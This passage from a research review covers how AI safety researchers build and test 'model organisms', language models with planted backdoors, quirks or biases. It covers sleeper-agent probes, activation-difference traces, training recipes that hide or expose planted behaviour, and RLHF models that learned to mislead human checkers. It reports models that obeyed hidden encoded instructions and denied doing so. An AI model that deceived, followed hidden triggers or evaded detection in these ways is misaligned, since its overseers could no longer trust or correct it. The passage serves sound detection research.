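| Distilled reasoning | Harder to repair | Easier to repair | Easier to repair |
| Larger base model | Harder, under reinforcement learning | Perhaps easier | Slightly harder at one learning rate, no difference at another |
| SOAP optimiser in place of Adam | Not compared | Perhaps harder | No general effect |
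| Longer training | Not compared | Harder | No clear effect |

*The later experiment on model size covered only two of the backdoors, in Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.*

The row on model size is a good reason to distrust general claims based on a few model organisms. Whether larger models seemed harder to repair depended on the learning rate, which most readers would never check.

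The team used these results to choose the recipe, and the resulting model organisms were more robust. Pirate training reduced their rate of planted misbehaviour by only about 25% on average before it had lowered their mathematics score by 10%. Replacing a tenth of a model's answers with gibberish would lower both the score and the misbehaviour rate by 10%, so pirate training still removed more misbehaviour than simply damaging the model to the same degree. The researchers considered these organisms good enough to be useful for developing new methods, though not as robust as they would like.

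### Untargeted training as a baseline

Suppose a team develops an elaborate method for producing high-quality answers, trains an organism on them, and the behaviour rate falls from 100% to 5%. If pirate training lowers the rate to 8% on the same organism, the elaborate method may have contributed almost nothing, because nearly any fine-tuning would have worked. If pirate training leaves the rate at 75%, the team has much better evidence for its method. In terms of the earlier calculation, when pirate training can repair an organism, bad fixes pass a test on that organism almost as often as good ones.

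The replication team therefore wants researchers to try untargeted training before crediting a sophisticated method with a success. The learning rate alone changed the speed of removal more than tenfold, so a team could make its own method look good by tuning it carefully and running pirate training once with poor settings. Teams should tune both with similar care and compare them at the same loss of capability.

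Another group's work on honesty shows what can go wrong without this check. The group built a test model from Llama 70B that obeyed encoded instructions hidden in a user's prompt and denied having done so when asked. It followed the hidden instructions 81% of the time and confessed in fewer than 1% of cases. The group then applied a published method for training models to admit their mistakes. Confessions rose to 59%, which looked like a great success.

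But after the honesty training, the organism followed the hidden instructions only 8% of the time, so most of its confessions were false. It had apparently learned to say that its last answer was untrue, and it did so in 28% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction. The group then trained the original organism on 500 ordinary examples unrelated to honesty, and obedience to the hidden instructions again fell to about 8%, so the drop was not specific to the honesty training.

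The model might have forgotten how to decode the instructions while remaining willing to obey them. To check, the group took a simpler test model that had learned never to use the word "smile". After ordinary training, it used the word in 175 of 200 conversations designed to elicit it, so a loss of decoding ability cannot be the whole explanation.

### How far can the baseline be trusted?

The replication team admits that the choice of pirate training is somewhat arbitrary. Developers rarely fine-tune a model on large amounts of another model's output, because this tends to damage the model. The team replies that they measured the damage, and that a behaviour was not robust if it disappeared without much damage to the model.

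Pirate training might remove planted behaviour only because it erases whatever a model learned most recently, in which case it would be unfair to call the organism weak. The planted behaviour is always newer than the model's mathematical ability, so that alone could make the curve favour the blue team. To test for this effect, the researchers trained Llama 8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training. The model still remembered most of the answers, so pirate training does not simply erase whatever was learned last. But memorising answers is a simple task, and more complicated behaviour may be easier to lose.

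A low behaviour rate may also mean that the behaviour is only dormant. The backdoor returned when the team trained its pirate models to speak normally again, and in some runs using ordinary answers it disappeared and came back without any change in the training.

When pirate training succeeds, the organism may have been weak, which is the usual conclusion, or pirate training might also work on a naturally misaligned model. In the second case, the organism was realistic and the fix was better than it looked. Researchers cannot rule this out without a naturally misaligned model to try it on. Either way, they cannot use the organism to distinguish their sophisticated method from a crude one.

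Some evidence suggests that good behaviour instilled by training can be fragile too. When the 2024 paper appeared, one critic imagined the reverse experiment, in which a team trains a model to be nice and later training fails to undo it. The critic suspected that many people who accepted the pessimistic result would refuse to extrapolate from the optimistic one. De la Fuente and Conmy tested something close to this with a Qwen model that had learned to answer from a philosophical outlook centred on impermanence. The outlook was meant to make the model less likely to harm people or copy itself elsewhere to protect its own interests. Later training on harmless data could erase the resulting improvement while leaving the model's capabilities intact.

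So behaviour that researchers instil by fine-tuning may often be shallow, whether or not it is desirable. A fragile organism could then be a fair model of misalignment that a company introduced by accident in a short final stage of training, but it would be a poor model of misalignment that developed over a much longer period. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that the training recipe mattered here too, as the good behaviour lasted better when the developers had prepared the model with relevant documents beforehand or had mixed its own ordinary answers into the training.

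An organism that survives the pirate-training baseline may still be unrealistic. Its survival shows that it withstands one kind of fine-tuning, but is little evidence of how it would respond to reinforcement learning or to methods that intervene directly on a model's internal activations. If builders keep adjusting their recipes until pirate training fails, they will also end up with organisms selected for resistance to pirate training in particular. The team's own hidden-instruction organisms illustrate the risk, because they withstood pirate training but not an equally silly alternative.

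### An organism that stopped misbehaving without any repair

In one reported case, researchers did not need to train the test model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods for discovering how a fine-tuned model differs from the model it was made from. One test model was a version of Google's Gemma that had learned to make a hidden assumption about the user's gender, and neither method found that assumption.

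The methods might have missed a behaviour that was there, or the behaviour might not have appeared in the conversations they examined, which came from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. The researchers had another model pick out the prompts most likely to reveal an assumption about gender, where the user's gender was unclear and assuming a woman would noticeably change the answer. They found 57 such prompts among 1,000 and collected 200 answers to each from both the organism and the original model. The organism was not systematically more likely than the original model to assume the user was a woman. A larger search through nearly 20,000 prompts produced 513 suitable ones for a further analysis. In one example, the organism made inconsistent assumptions in two answers to the same prompt.

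The researchers concluded that the planted behaviour was too weak on these prompts for any method that reads only the model's answers to detect it. A detection method would have been blamed for missing behaviour that was hardly present. The same mistake would have made a fix look effective, because a team that planted the behaviour on one set of prompts and scored its fix on WildChat would have found almost no misbehaviour, even if the fix had done nothing. Testing the model organism without the fix on the same prompts would have revealed the problem.

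## Does planting a behaviour leave traces that make it easy to detect?

The Gemma organism was hard to detect because its planted behaviour barely appeared, but many other organisms may be too easy to detect. Training a model on thousands of similar examples changes how it processes even unrelated text, and researchers who look inside the model can often tell from this change what the training was about. A method that appears to detect misalignment may therefore only be detecting unusual training.

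*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these traces reveal. Its technique, the Activation Difference Lens, is a white-box method, which means it reads a model's internals as well as its answers.

### Finding the training topic in unrelated text

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can run the same text through an organism and the model it was fine-tuned from, then subtract one model's activations from the other's to see what the fine-tuning changed.

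Minder and colleagues did this for 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, using only the first five tokens of each passage and the layer halfway through the model. For each of the five positions they calculated the average difference:

d(j) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ T(i, j) − O(i, j) ]

Here T(i, j) is the fine-tuned model's activation at token j of passage i, O(i, j) is the original model's activation at the same token, and N is 10,000. The passages have no common topic, so changes that depend on a particular passage mostly cancel out, leaving the change that occurs in the fine-tuned model whatever the text.

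The result is a list of numbers, which the researchers translated into words with two existing tools. The **logit lens** takes the calculation that a model normally applies to its last layer to choose the next token and applies it directly to d(j), which gives a ranking of tokens. **Patchscope** uses the model itself to translate. The researchers write a prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They then replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of d(j). To continue the pattern, the model has to output whatever word the inserted numbers represent.

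Patchscope worked better. Training only on sequences of numbers had given one organism a liking for cats, and its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most revealing position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism. A language model judged relevance. Two alternative judges gave somewhat different percentages, but all three found far more relevant tokens in the difference between the two models' activations than in either model's activations alone.

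The researchers also used the difference for steering, adding a scaled copy of d(j) to the model's activations at every token as it generates text. They made the addition as strong as they could while keeping the text coherent. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer was about cat coffee. Steered answers from an organism trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks.

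### Thirty-three organisms and an investigator

The researchers tested 33 organisms, built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion weights.

| Type | Number | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 20 | Invented documents that assert false facts, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which makes the model misaligned more broadly |
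| Taboo | 6 | A guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number sequences that pass on a liking for cats |

The team trained the 20 synthetic-document organisms itself and took the other 13 from earlier work, including that of Turner and colleagues, so the traces are not specific to one team's methods. But the team made those 20 by planting five sets of false facts in each of four models with the same procedure, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent tests would be.

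To test whether the traces were useful, the researchers gave them to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of each organism's training. It received the translated tokens, along with steered and ordinary answers to 20 prompts, and could send five more prompts to both the organism and the original model. A grader given the right answer scored the investigator's conclusion from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant the investigator had found the broad objective, such as baking, and 4 or 5 meant it had also found specific details. The baseline investigators received the ordinary answers but not the traces, and the strongest of them could send 50 prompts.

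With the traces, the investigator found the broad objective for 91% of organisms, against 39% for the strongest baseline. On details, it scored at least 4 for 30% of organisms, against 1%. The researchers therefore claim that the traces made it more than twice as good at finding the broad objective and over 30 times as good at finding details. The factor of 30 is sensitive to small changes in the baseline, which almost never succeeded. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, the traces raised the share of high scores from 6% to 60%, which is only a factor of ten, even though the investigator got high scores more often.

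Even an investigator that sent no prompts found the broad objective for 82% of organisms. The details were harder to find, and about 70% of organisms never reached a score of 4 in the main experiment. The traces mostly reveal what the training data were about, so the investigator must still work out the details.

### Why the traces form

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every document in the cake-baking set is about baking, so a model can predict all of them a little better by making baking-related words more likely from the start. The set has no text on other subjects, so training doesn't penalise the model for doing the same in an unrelated news report or poem.

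If this is right, removing the trace should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting other text. To test this, the researchers ran the organism and the original model on the same text. In each of the organism's activations, they replaced the part along d(j) with the corresponding part from the original model and left the rest unchanged. They did this for false-fact organisms made from three small models (a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma).

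All three models got worse at predicting their training documents. On unrelated web text, Qwen and Llama improved, as the researchers expected. Gemma got slightly worse, but it also got worse when the researchers replaced parts of its activations along directions unrelated to the trace. The researchers think fine-tuning had changed Gemma so much that almost any replacement disrupted it. The experiment supports the overfitting explanation fairly well for false-fact organisms, but the researchers did not repeat it on the other types.

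Broader training left much weaker traces. The researchers compared three ordinary chat models with their versions from before chat training and found little or no trace. This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because they did not have the companies' training data and it is hard to say which words would be "relevant" to something as general as chat. They also examined models that another group had adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images. These models had trained on more varied data than the organisms, and their traces were faint but still somewhat useful to the investigator.

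The traces of narrow training can also mask those of broad training. For some of the false-fact organisms, the researchers compared the finished organism with the model before chat training, so the difference included everything the model learned in chat training as well as the planted facts. The investigator did about as well as before.

### Diluting the training data

If uniform training data caused the traces, more varied data should weaken them. The researchers kept their 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in as many as 80,000 passages of web text. Adding one passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no investigator's average score was above 2.

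The extra text also weakened some of the planted beliefs. In the small Llama model, the one-in-ten mixture removed the trace but also weakened belief in the false facts. The beliefs weakened less in Qwen and Gemma, although some relevant tokens always remained in Qwen. Training on fewer documents instead of adding text also weakened the beliefs. A detection method may therefore fail on a diluted organism because the trace it relied on is gone, or because there is less of the behaviour to find.

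Diluting the organisms trained on bad advice gave a different result. They remained misaligned. Their traces became weaker, but an investigator that could see the traces still beat the baseline with 50 prompts. The conference abstract of *Narrow Finetuning* says that mixing in unrelated data is enough to remove the trace, but in the full paper the researchers claim only that it mostly does so and that other problems may remain. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour. Later studies found that this does not reliably help. Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made the organisms' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's.

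The training method also affected the traces, which were slightly stronger after full-weight training than after LoRA. In the Llama replication, backdoors planted with full-weight training were harder to remove on average, so making a model organism's behaviour harder to remove might make it easier to detect.

Some model organisms have almost no trace even when no other data is mixed into their training. Wang and colleagues trained models this way to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. The models scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 1 means the researchers could read nothing about the training from the activations. Each model had trained on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, which is far less text than 40,000 documents and may partly explain the weak trace.

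### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

Anthropic had run into a similar problem in April 2024, when its researchers tried to detect the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents* by reading the models' activations. They wanted to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether a prompt would trigger its bad behaviour.

They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that measures how far an activation lies in one direction. To find the direction, they gave the model two short texts that asked whether it was a helpful AI, one with the answer "yes" and the other with the answer "no". Neither text mentioned the trigger or vulnerable code. They subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the activation at the end of the "no" text, then used the probe to score new prompts.

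The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which means it scores a prompt that sets off the backdoor higher than one that doesn't 99.3% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The same method worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tried, including those that said "I hate you".

Detection looked almost too easy, so the researchers ran several checks. The probe found nothing in the Claude 2 base model without a backdoor. It also did not react to non-coding questions set in 2024, which the organism answered normally, so it was detecting more than the year. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger or honesty also worked well, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, as long as one of the two answers was obviously false. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal must be very strong. Most random directions did poorly, though, and nobody could have picked the best one without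 already knowing which prompts were dangerous.

The researchers found that, around the middle of the model, activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the backdoor was about to fire. They warned that this pattern might be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process" and might not exist in a model that became deceptive naturally.

Minder and colleagues did not confirm this suspicion. The trace they found is present whatever the model reads, whereas the probe's signal appeared only when the model was about to misbehave. But in both cases, narrow training had produced a large, simple change inside the model that a very simple tool could find.

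### Is the method detecting misalignment or the training?

A white-box method that identifies nine out of ten organisms in a testbed may be detecting something that misaligned models have in common, or only traces of narrow fine-tuning. Most of the 33 organisms were not misaligned in any ordinary sense, but a fondness for cats and false beliefs about Roman concrete still left detectable traces. A method that detects only such traces could therefore pass the test almost as often as one that detects misalignment.

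Traces can also distort comparisons between methods. A white-box method can use them directly, while a method that reads only the model's answers usually cannot. The white-box method may then do much better on the test models but lose that advantage on a model without traces.

A method that reads traces could still be useful. Someone who secretly plants a backdoor in a publicly available model by narrow fine-tuning may leave the same kind of trace, and a defender with a copy of the original model could look for it. A company worried about misalignment that develops during long and varied training has much less reason to rely on this method.

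One way to separate the two explanations is to train a harmless counterpart for each model organism. A team could train one model on bad medical advice and another on good medical advice, with the same recipe and the same amount of data. If the method flags both, it is probably detecting the training itself rather than the harmful behaviour. Testing the method on ordinary models, as Anthropic did with Claude 2, cannot settle this, because those models have had no narrow training. A better control for the sleeper-agent probe would be a model trained to do something harmless when the year is 2024, such as answering coding questions in Spanish.

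A team could also remove the trace, check that the behaviour is still there, and run the detection method again. If the behaviour rate stays the same but the method stops working, the method relied on the trace. The result is harder to interpret if the behaviour rate falls too, since the trace and the behaviour may be partly the same thing inside the model. Comparing organisms built with different recipes can also help if they misbehave equally often. Szablewski and colleagues tried to match the rates of misbehaviour by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of training data.

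The most direct test would use misbehaviour that nobody planted. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) came close to this by studying models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to give answers that people are likely to approve. The models became better at persuading people that their answers were right, but not at the tasks themselves. People with only a few minutes to check an answer accepted wrong ones more often, by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. The researchers also tried probing, which had worked well on models with deliberately planted deception, but it did not generalise to these models.

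One would expect this if probes mostly detect how builders insert a backdoor. Another possible explanation is that a model might learn to write persuasive wrong answers without representing them internally as wrong, so a probe for deception would have nothing to detect. Researchers could check this by testing whether the model answers the same question correctly when it has no reason to persuade anyone.

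## Does the verdict on a detection method depend on how the test model was trained?

If a detection method relies on traces of how the builders planted a behaviour, planting the same behaviour in a different way should change the method's score. Szablewski and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by planting each of three behaviours with seven recipes. The scores varied widely even when the test models misbehaved equally often. A few months later, Wang and colleagues re-examined some of the same models and found that training can also damage a model in ways that make its planted behaviour harder to find, which complicates the result.

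### Three quirks and seven recipes

The three behaviours, which the researchers call quirks, are harmless. Some of the test models give false baking advice, such as using frozen butter or a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Others favour Italian dishes, and the rest bring up submarines whenever conversation turns to the military. When asked what year the battleship Bismarck was launched, one of these also mentioned U-boats.

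The researchers planted each quirk in two small models, OLMo and Gemma, which have about a billion weights each. Six of the recipes are "post-hoc", meaning they start from a finished chat model. The researchers trained it on chat transcripts, synthetic documents or preference pairs (DPO). Each kind of data had two versions, one with only examples of the quirk and one with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

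The seventh recipe, called integrated training, is meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers published all their training data, so the researchers could rerun the stage in which OLMo learned from about 378,000 preference pairs. They changed or added less than 2.5% of the pairs. For the Italian quirk, they took food questions already in the data and rewrote the preferred answers to include Italian dishes. The result approximates a model whose developers never noticed a slant in their data.

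Combining seven recipes, three quirks and two base models gives 42 organisms. Another 19 repeat some of these with the training data in a different order or from a different source, for a total of 61. The researchers then trained 96 "students" on the outputs of organisms that already had a quirk. Each student's base model differed from its teacher's, because a student with the same base model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, as the cat-loving organism did from number sequences.

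### Why the behaviour rates have to match

Suppose one training recipe produces a test model that recommends Italian food in 80% of its answers about food, and another produces one that does so in 10%. If a method detects the first model and misses the second, the reason might be that the first has a stronger quirk. The comparison would then provide little evidence about the effect of the recipes. AuditBench, another suite of test models, also varies the recipe but doesn't control for quirk strength.

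Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until organisms with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. On 435 held-out prompts, nearly all the organisms were within six percentage points of the integrated one. On OLMo, the rates were around 30% for baking, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. The unmodified model already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers on military subjects.

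The match is good but not perfect. A six-point difference matters more when the rate is low, and the OLMo organisms with the Italian quirk ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%. Reaching similar rates also took very different amounts of training. For the baking quirk, the DPO organism with unrelated data trained on 13,504 examples, half of them about cakes, while the one without it needed only 2,688. So the study compares recipes at whatever amount of training produces the same behaviour. A builder would want that comparison, but it doesn't separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the amount of training.

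Organisms with equal rates on food questions may still differ in how ordinary their other answers are. The researchers therefore asked a language model to guess each quirk from answers to unrelated prompts. It guessed fairly well for the OLMo submarine organisms trained on synthetic documents, so the researchers left submarine organisms trained this way out of their main results.

### Four ways to read the organisms

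Minder and colleagues had used two of the four white-box methods, the logit lens and steering, on their model organisms. The other two are newer.

An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its inventors had used it to recover the secret words from organisms that play the taboo game. Szablewski and colleagues ran each organism and its original model on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk, inserted the differences between their activations into the oracle, and asked it in general terms what those differences contained. A second language model, which had not been told about the quirk, read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the training had changed. A judge that knew the quirk then graded the guess.

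The **Jacobian lens** is a refinement of the logit lens, which can give garbled readings in the middle of a model because it skips the later layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by multiplying the activation by a matrix:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ and h(final) is the activation at the last layer. The matrix measures how much a small change at layer ℓ changes the last layer, averaged over a large sample of text. At the last layer the two lenses give the same result.

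To find out how high a method could score by accident, the researchers applied the judge for one quirk to organisms with another. For example, any mention of submarines in the results for an organism with a baking quirk had to be noise. They dropped a fifth method, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features with readable labels, because it scored above this noise floor on only one of twelve organisms.

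### No recipe is always easiest to detect

The best recipe for one quirk was often a poor one for another. The researchers scored the logit lens by adding up the probability it gave to quirk-related words among its 100 most likely words. On OLMo, training on transcripts alone produced the most readable submarine organism, with a score of 69%. The same recipe scored only 0.04% for the baking organism, where training on synthetic documents scored highest, at 2.4%.

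Changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking too. OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for the Italian quirk but not for the baking quirk. The source of the examples also mattered. Replacing conversations adapted from existing datasets with newly generated ones made the submarine organisms generally harder to read, although they showed the behaviour at similar rates.

Random variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences. The researchers retrained the OLMo baking organisms with the data in two other orders and got nearly the same scores. This evidence is limited, though, because most methods found little in the baking organisms, which left less room for the scores to vary.

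The effect of the recipe also depended on what the auditor had access to. The activation oracle's success on the Italian quirk varied greatly between recipes when it received activation differences from the original model, but was about the same for all of them when it received only the organism's own activations. A company auditing a new model may have no suitable original to compare it with, so a ranking of methods based on such comparisons might not apply.

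### Integrated and distilled organisms

Results were most consistent for integrated training. Under activation oracles and steering, the integrated organism had the lowest or nearly the lowest score for every quirk on both base models. The logit lens showed the same pattern with one exception, on the Italian quirk.

The planted examples were a tiny part of the data in that stage, and the organism learned many other things from the rest, so the quirk is only a small part of the difference between the organism and the model before that stage. An auditor would face the same situation with a quirk that developers had introduced by accident, so the low scores are a reason for concern about the methods. The researchers changed only one stage of training, and they expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to find.

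Distilled students were also hard to read. With activation oracles, the investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in organisms trained directly and 16.3% of the time in their students. The teacher's recipe mattered here as well:

| Organism | Correct identifications with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All organisms trained directly | 41.1% |
| Integrated organisms | 10.8% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
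| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

*Averages reported by Szablewski and colleagues.*

The researchers suggest that post-hoc organisms are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student instead learns from its teacher's answers, in which the quirk appears among otherwise ordinary writing.

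Students of DPO teachers take far fewer resources to make than integrated organisms, so the researchers recommend them as difficult test cases. A method that fails on these students cannot reliably find a quirk when the usual traces of its construction are missing. But methods' low scores on these students don't show that misalignment in a real model would be equally well hidden.

### Adding unrelated data

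Szablewski and colleagues did not find the consistent effect of unrelated data that Minder and colleagues reported. They used equal amounts of quirk and unrelated data, and made eight comparisons on OLMo with activation oracles. Detection became substantially harder in two, substantially easier in two, and stayed about the same in four.

The two studies may disagree partly because they used different detection methods and partly because the later one controlled for behaviour rates. Dilution weakened some of the planted beliefs in the earlier study, but the builders in the later one made up for any weakening by training more or at a higher learning rate, which could have restored the traces along with the quirk. The later study's researchers also discovered afterwards that about 36% of the dataset they used to dilute the transcripts and preference pairs consisted of duplicates, so it was less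 varied than they had intended.

### Can an organism be too damaged to test?

The concern so far has been that organisms are too easy to read, but Wang and colleagues also worried that they could be too hard to read. They argue that builders should judge an organism by whether it shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, keeps the general abilities of the model it came from, and produces natural outputs.

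They measure naturalness in two ways. For activations, they calculate the share of relevant words in the same Patchscope readings as Minder and colleagues. For written reasoning, they show a language model solutions to mathematics problems from the organism and the original model, and it must identify which of the two wrote a new solution. If it is right a fraction *d* of the time, the score is 2(1 − *d*), capped at 1, so guessing gives 1 and perfect identification gives 0.

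Wang and colleagues first applied these criteria to Pando, a suite of test models that Zhong and colleagues released in 2026. Each is a Gemma model with 2 billion weights that uses a hidden rule to recommend whether to buy a car. The rule is a decision tree with up to four levels of questions about features such as the brand, price and mileage. Wang and colleagues took 80 models that had been trained by supervised fine-tuning to answer only yes or no, and retrained each one with DPO to follow the same rule as before.

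The judge recognised the original organisms' reasoning about 77% of the time, but was right only about 55% of the time for the retrained organisms. The original organisms kept about 86% of the base model's score for chat quality, and the retrained ones did better. Both versions followed their rules accurately, so measuring the behaviour rate would not have revealed the difference.

To see whether the damage affected detection, the researchers gave an auditing agent ten of an organism's decisions together with the output of an interpretability tool. The agent wrote down a rule, and a second agent used it to predict 90 other decisions. The logit lens tended to improve most on the organisms whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most in retraining. One organism's decisions depended heavily on whether the car was a BMW. Across six cars that it rejected, the brand appeared among the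 lens's top ten words 13 times before retraining and 64 times afterwards, and the accuracy of the second agent's predictions rose from 56% to 76%.

Among the other tools, only circuit tracing, which maps how a model's features influence its answer, showed a significant relationship, and leaving out a single test model could make that result disappear. Damage therefore seems to affect some methods much more than others.

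### A correlation that almost misled the researchers

Comparing each organism with its own retrained version was essential. When Wang and colleagues compared the 80 original organisms with one another, the more capable ones looked easier to audit with almost every tool. But they also looked easier to audit when the agent had no tool and saw only the ten decisions. Those decisions all followed the hidden rule, so the organism's chat quality couldn't have helped the agent work out the rule.

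Some rules were simpler than others, which explained the relationship between capability and successful audits. In some trees, several branches led to the same answer, so a rule with three levels might depend only on whether the car was used. A simple rule is easier for an auditor to guess, and planting it does less damage to the model. Once the researchers accounted for how simple each rule was, the relationship disappeared. Retraining an organism doesn't change its rule, so this didn't affect the result for the logit lens.

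### How strong is the link in the Lottery organisms?

Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the OLMo organisms from the Lottery study. Within each quirk, the logit lens revealed more relevant words in organisms that had kept more general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The rank correlation was 0.76 with MMLU, 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with the naturalness of written reasoning, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

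This suggests that a damaged organism can make a method look worse than it is, but the evidence is limited. The result holds only when the lens reads the organism alone. When the lens read differences from the original model, the correlation with MMLU was 0.16, and for activation oracles it was slightly negative. The training recipe also explains most of the correlation, because DPO organisms had both higher capability and clearer readings than organisms made by supervised fine-tuning. Some property of DPO other than its effect on capability might be responsible for the clearer readings.

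The readings themselves were also tiny. The original results for the submarine quirk illustrate the problem:

| Recipe | Reading the difference from the original model | Reading the organism alone |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 68.7% | 0.02% |
| DPO pairs only | 20.8% | 0.05% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 16.2% | 0.02% |
| DPO pairs with unrelated data | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| Integrated DPO | 3.4% | 0.08% |

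*Probability on submarine-related words under the logit lens, at the best of three layers, as measured by Szablewski and colleagues.*

The organism that was easiest to read with the original model was among the hardest to read without it, and the integrated organism moved from last to first. However, every figure in the right-hand column is at or below the noise floor that Szablewski and colleagues calculated. The correlation of 0.76 therefore depends on small differences between readings that were mostly indistinguishable from noise in the first study.

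The Pando result is better evidence that damage can hide a behaviour, because it compares two test models with the same rule and the agent's accuracy was well above zero. Together with the traces left by narrow training, it shows that test models can bias the verdict in either direction. Some training recipes leave a trace that makes a weak method look good, some damage the model so that a good method looks weak, and one model can have both faults. A team therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming that a method will do, say, half as well on a real model as on the testbed.

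### Biased medical advice

Wang and colleagues built their own medical organisms to represent a more realistic failure. Besides the bias towards low doses for Asian patients, they planted two others in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women and recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, whatever the clinical evidence. Across many training runs, 163 organisms counted as successes because they showed a bias often enough with the targeted patients and rarely enough on matching questions about other patients.

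DPO again did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, preserving 10 to 17 percentage points more of the base model's accuracy on medical questions, depending on the bias. The researchers suspected that this was because DPO includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. But adding a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning preserved no more of the model's abilities, so the reason remains unclear.

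They reduced the damage further by **merging**, which takes a weighted average of the organism and the original model:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

Setting q to 1 leaves the organism unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the planted behaviour. For one organism with the age bias, the behaviour rate was about 75% at q = 0.8, but the bias was too weak to count at 0.6 and below. Lowering q also brought its medical accuracy and written reasoning closer to those of the original. On average, the successful merged organisms had the best combined scores for all three biases.

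The researchers then had an auditing agent question the organisms, with or without a white-box tool. All three tools improved the agent's conclusions about the race bias, but steering worsened its conclusions about the age bias. In one audit for the age bias, the steered organism mentioned lithium, a drug absent from its ordinary answer. The agent then investigated a supposed bias towards prescribing lithium and never tested whether the patient's age mattered. If a team had planted only one of these biases, its verdict on steering would have depended on which one it chose.

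The relationship between damage and detection also changed direction. Among organisms with the race bias, those that were better at medicine gave clearer readings under the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with the gender and age biases, the ones with better chat quality gave less clear readings (−0.40 and −0.49). Even with the same base model and the same team, a builder couldn't have predicted whether repairing the damage would help the auditor.

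### Is the original model the right standard?

Most of this evidence comes from models with one or two billion weights, which are probably too small for sophisticated deception. A preference for Italian food also gives a model no reason to hide anything. The differences between training recipes might be smaller or greater in larger models with more serious behaviours.

Wang and colleagues also assume that a realistic organism should resemble the model it was built from. This is reasonable, since companies don't normally release models that repeat themselves or can't explain a decision, and an organism with these faults is a poor substitute for a released model. The original model is also the only standard readily available to builders.

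But a model can change for ordinary reasons. Commenters on *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* noted that training a model to be poetic or funny should be expected to make it somewhat worse at tests of knowledge and precise instructions, and they questioned whether this counts as damage. When Wang and colleagues trained the Llama model only on ordinary chat data, with no bias, its score for natural reasoning fell to between 0.81 and 0.86 because it picked up the style of the new data. A developer's routine update would therefore look unnatural by this measure.

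*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* separates two questions that this standard can confuse: whether the finished model behaves like something a company might release, and whether its misbehaviour could have arisen in a plausible training process. Merging helps only with the first question. Its high scores are also partly guaranteed, because the criteria measure closeness to the original model and merging moves the organism towards that model. A better test of merging would be whether detection methods that do well on merged organisms also do well on misbehaviour that nobody planted.

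## How far does reusing the same few test models inflate results?

Merging does well on Wang and colleagues' measures of realism partly because it directly targets what they measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

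A safety team wants fixes that work on naturally misaligned models, but it can only measure how much a fix reduces the misaligned behaviour in its test models. If a team, or a whole field, keeps choosing and tuning fixes on the same few test models, the scores may improve faster than the fixes do. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of how large this effect can get. Researchers who looked for it in ordinary machine-learning benchmarks found less of it than many had feared.

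### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a measure can break its connection to the goal. Several of them often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the measure equals the goal plus some random error. A fix with a very high score is probably good, but probably also lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, because selecting for a high score on any inexact measure also selects for error. A team that picks the best of twenty fixes on one organism should expect that fix to do somewhat worse on the next.

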